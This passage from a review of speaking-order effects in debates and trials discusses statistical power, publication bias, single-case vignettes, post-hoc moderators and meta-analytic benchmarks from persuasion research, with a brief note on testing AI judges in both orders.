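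*There is no primacy effect in interpersonal perception* (2020) found a different result for impressions based on real behaviour. In a series of preregistered analyses, people judged others in several situations, and judgments from the later situations were more strongly related to the overall impression. Studies that use lists of adjectives may therefore exaggerate how much first impressions matter when people can keep watching someone. Neither kind of study provides much evidence about debates, where the second speaker tries to counter the first.

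### How many judges a test needs

Many experiments on order were too small to detect a moderate effect. Suppose that a side wins 55 percent of verdicts when it speaks last and 45 percent when it speaks first. The number of judges needed in each order is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two win rates. The 1.96 sets the usual 5 percent threshold for significance, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap. Here

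$$n = \frac{7.84 \times 0.495}{0.01} \approx 390.$$

Detecting a 20-point gap, such as 60 against 40 percent, requires about 95 judges per order, roughly a quarter of the number needed to detect a 10-point gap.

None of the table's experiments with people had 390 participants in each order. If Engel and colleagues divided their participants evenly, they had about 110 per order, enough to detect a 20-point gap but not a 10-point one. Bond and colleagues had 59 per order, and Qiao and Lagnado had about 40 in each group of their first study. For *Serial Effects of Evidence on Legal Decision-Making*, Enescu and Kuhn (2012) sent a filmed mock trial, with three witnesses in varying order, to a much larger group of 1,831 Swiss criminal judges, but the strength of such a test depends on how many reply.

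Ratings need smaller samples than verdicts, because a rating of 60 percent carries more information than a vote for "guilty". In Qiao and Lagnado's second study, ratings had a standard deviation of about 23 points. With that much spread, detecting a 10-point gap takes about 85 people per order, and detecting a 5-point gap takes about 340. The study had 45 people in one order and 48 in the other, so even a real 5-point effect would often produce a non-significant result like the 5-point gap it found.

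Small samples also make published effects look too large. With 40 judges per order, a gap in verdicts has to reach about 22 points to be significant. If the true gap is 10 points, about one study in seven will find a significant one, and nearly all of those studies will overstate it by a factor of two or more. If journals published only the significant results, readers would see an average gap of about 27 points.

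It's hard to tell how much this has distorted the record, because unpublished null results can't be counted. Some null results are published, including two of Qiao and Lagnado's three comparisons. Wojciechowski and colleagues state that they did not preregister their experiments, and based their sample size on how many legal professionals they could recruit, which was probably unavoidable with judges and prosecutors.

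Researchers who study AI judges have an easier task, because a model can read the same debate in both orders without remembering the first reading. Suppose that reversing the order changes the verdict in 20 percent of debates, with the last speaker favored in 15 percent and the first speaker in 5 percent. The order gap is 10 points, and about 155 debates, or 310 readings, are enough to detect it. With separate judges for each order, detecting it would take about 780 readings.

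### One case at a time

Most of these experiments used a single case, so a large sample measures the order effect precisely for that case but provides little evidence about others. Suppose the order gap averages +5 points across all possible cases, where a positive gap means recency and a negative gap means primacy, with a standard deviation of 10 points between cases. A researcher who picks one case at random has a 31 percent chance of picking one whose true gap is negative. Testing ten thousand participants on that case would make the researcher more certain of primacy, without revealing that the average across cases is recency.

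The size of the order effect seems to vary between cases. Wojciechowski and colleagues used six cases and found that it depended on the combination of the case and the reader's profession. The study had 18 prosecutors and 22 attorneys, so the details are unreliable, but the finding is a reason to distrust any general figure that comes from one vignette.

The strength of individual items may explain part of the variation. Schweitzer and Nuñez (2021), in *The effect of evidence order on jurors' verdicts*, gave mock jurors two strong and two weak pieces of evidence in a homicide trial. Verdicts showed a recency effect when a strong piece came last. The study found no primacy effect.

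### Explanations that came after the results

Researchers have attributed conflicting results to variables such as the delay between speeches, the listener's interest, the number and difficulty of the arguments, the response mode, confidence and experience. Psychologists call such variables *moderators*. Many of these explanations are sensible, but a researcher who looks for moderators after seeing the data will sometimes find one by chance. Even if order has the same effect on everybody, testing five unrelated moderators gives a 23 percent chance that at least one looks significant.

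Real moderators are also hard to detect. Suppose order has no effect on people who judge only at the end, but produces a 10-point gap in verdicts among people who judge after every speech. Detecting that difference takes about 780 people in each of four groups, or more than 3,000 in total. This is partly why finding a significant gap in one group but not in another is weak evidence that the groups differ.

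Response mode is the most credible moderator, because Hogarth and Einhorn's model predicted its effect before most of the later experiments. However, the stolen-money study found no significant difference between response modes, and the comparison in the homeopathy experiments was unplanned.

According to Pietsch and Messier, both earlier accounting reviews concluded that further research on order effects would add little unless it included more variables, such as time pressure and accountability. Adding variables could improve predictions, but it could also produce more explanations that each fit only one experiment, unless researchers state their predictions in advance and use much larger samples.

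### How order compares with other choices in persuasion

O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalysed 30 meta-analyses of choices such as whether to tell a story, use humour or mention the opposing view. The meta-analyses covered 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants. None of them examined speaking order, but they provide a useful benchmark for the size of order effects.

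The typical choice between versions of a message had a small effect on persuasion, with a median correlation of 0.10. When opinion is evenly split, that corresponds to a gap of 10 percentage points in verdicts (55 against 45 percent). On a rating scale with the spread that Qiao and Lagnado found, it corresponds to about 5 points. Detecting a correlation of this size takes about 780 participants in total, but the median study had 161.

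By this standard, the order effects in the table are quite large. The median gap of 9 points in ratings corresponds to a correlation of about 0.19. O'Keefe and Hoeken report the same average difference between strong and weak arguments. It would be surprising if the order of the speeches usually mattered as much as the quality of the arguments, so the published gaps may well be too high. Alternatively, experiments on order may use evenly balanced cases, in which people are easier to sway.

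O'Keefe and Hoeken also used *prediction intervals* to measure how much effects vary between studies. A prediction interval is the range that should contain the true effect in 95 percent of similar future studies. For 28 of the 30 choices, this range included both positive and negative values, so the version that works better on average could still do worse on a particular occasion.

Moderators did not help much. For the 15 of the 30 choices with enough studies, O'Keefe and Hoeken looked for the condition, such as a certain type of audience, under which each choice had its largest average effect. The correlation typically rose by only 0.06, and 13 of the 15 prediction intervals still included effects in both directions. The moderators were mostly simple ones that researchers could code from published reports. Response mode might do better, but that would be unusual.

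### When an average near zero is misleading

Across 107 studies with 20,111 participants, one-sided and two-sided messages were about equally persuasive on average, with a correlation of −0.002. That average is fairly precise (95 percent confidence interval −0.035 to +0.030), but the prediction interval, which estimates the range of effects to expect in new studies, runs from −0.28 to +0.27. If verdicts were evenly split overall, an effect at either end would be a difference of about 28 percentage points. The range is wide partly because the average combines different kinds of two-sided message. Those that mention the opposing arguments without refuting them were less persuasive than one-sided messages.

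Speaking order could easily behave the same way. For example, an average over the four patterns of delay in Miller and Campbell's vaporizer trial would hide most of what they found. Averaging across judges can also hide an effect. If half of all judges give a side 20 points more support when it speaks last, and the other half give it 20 points less, the average gap is zero, but the order changes the verdict in at least a fifth of cases. A meta-analysis of speaking order would need to estimate that variation as well as the average, which requires many cases and many judges tested with the same procedure.
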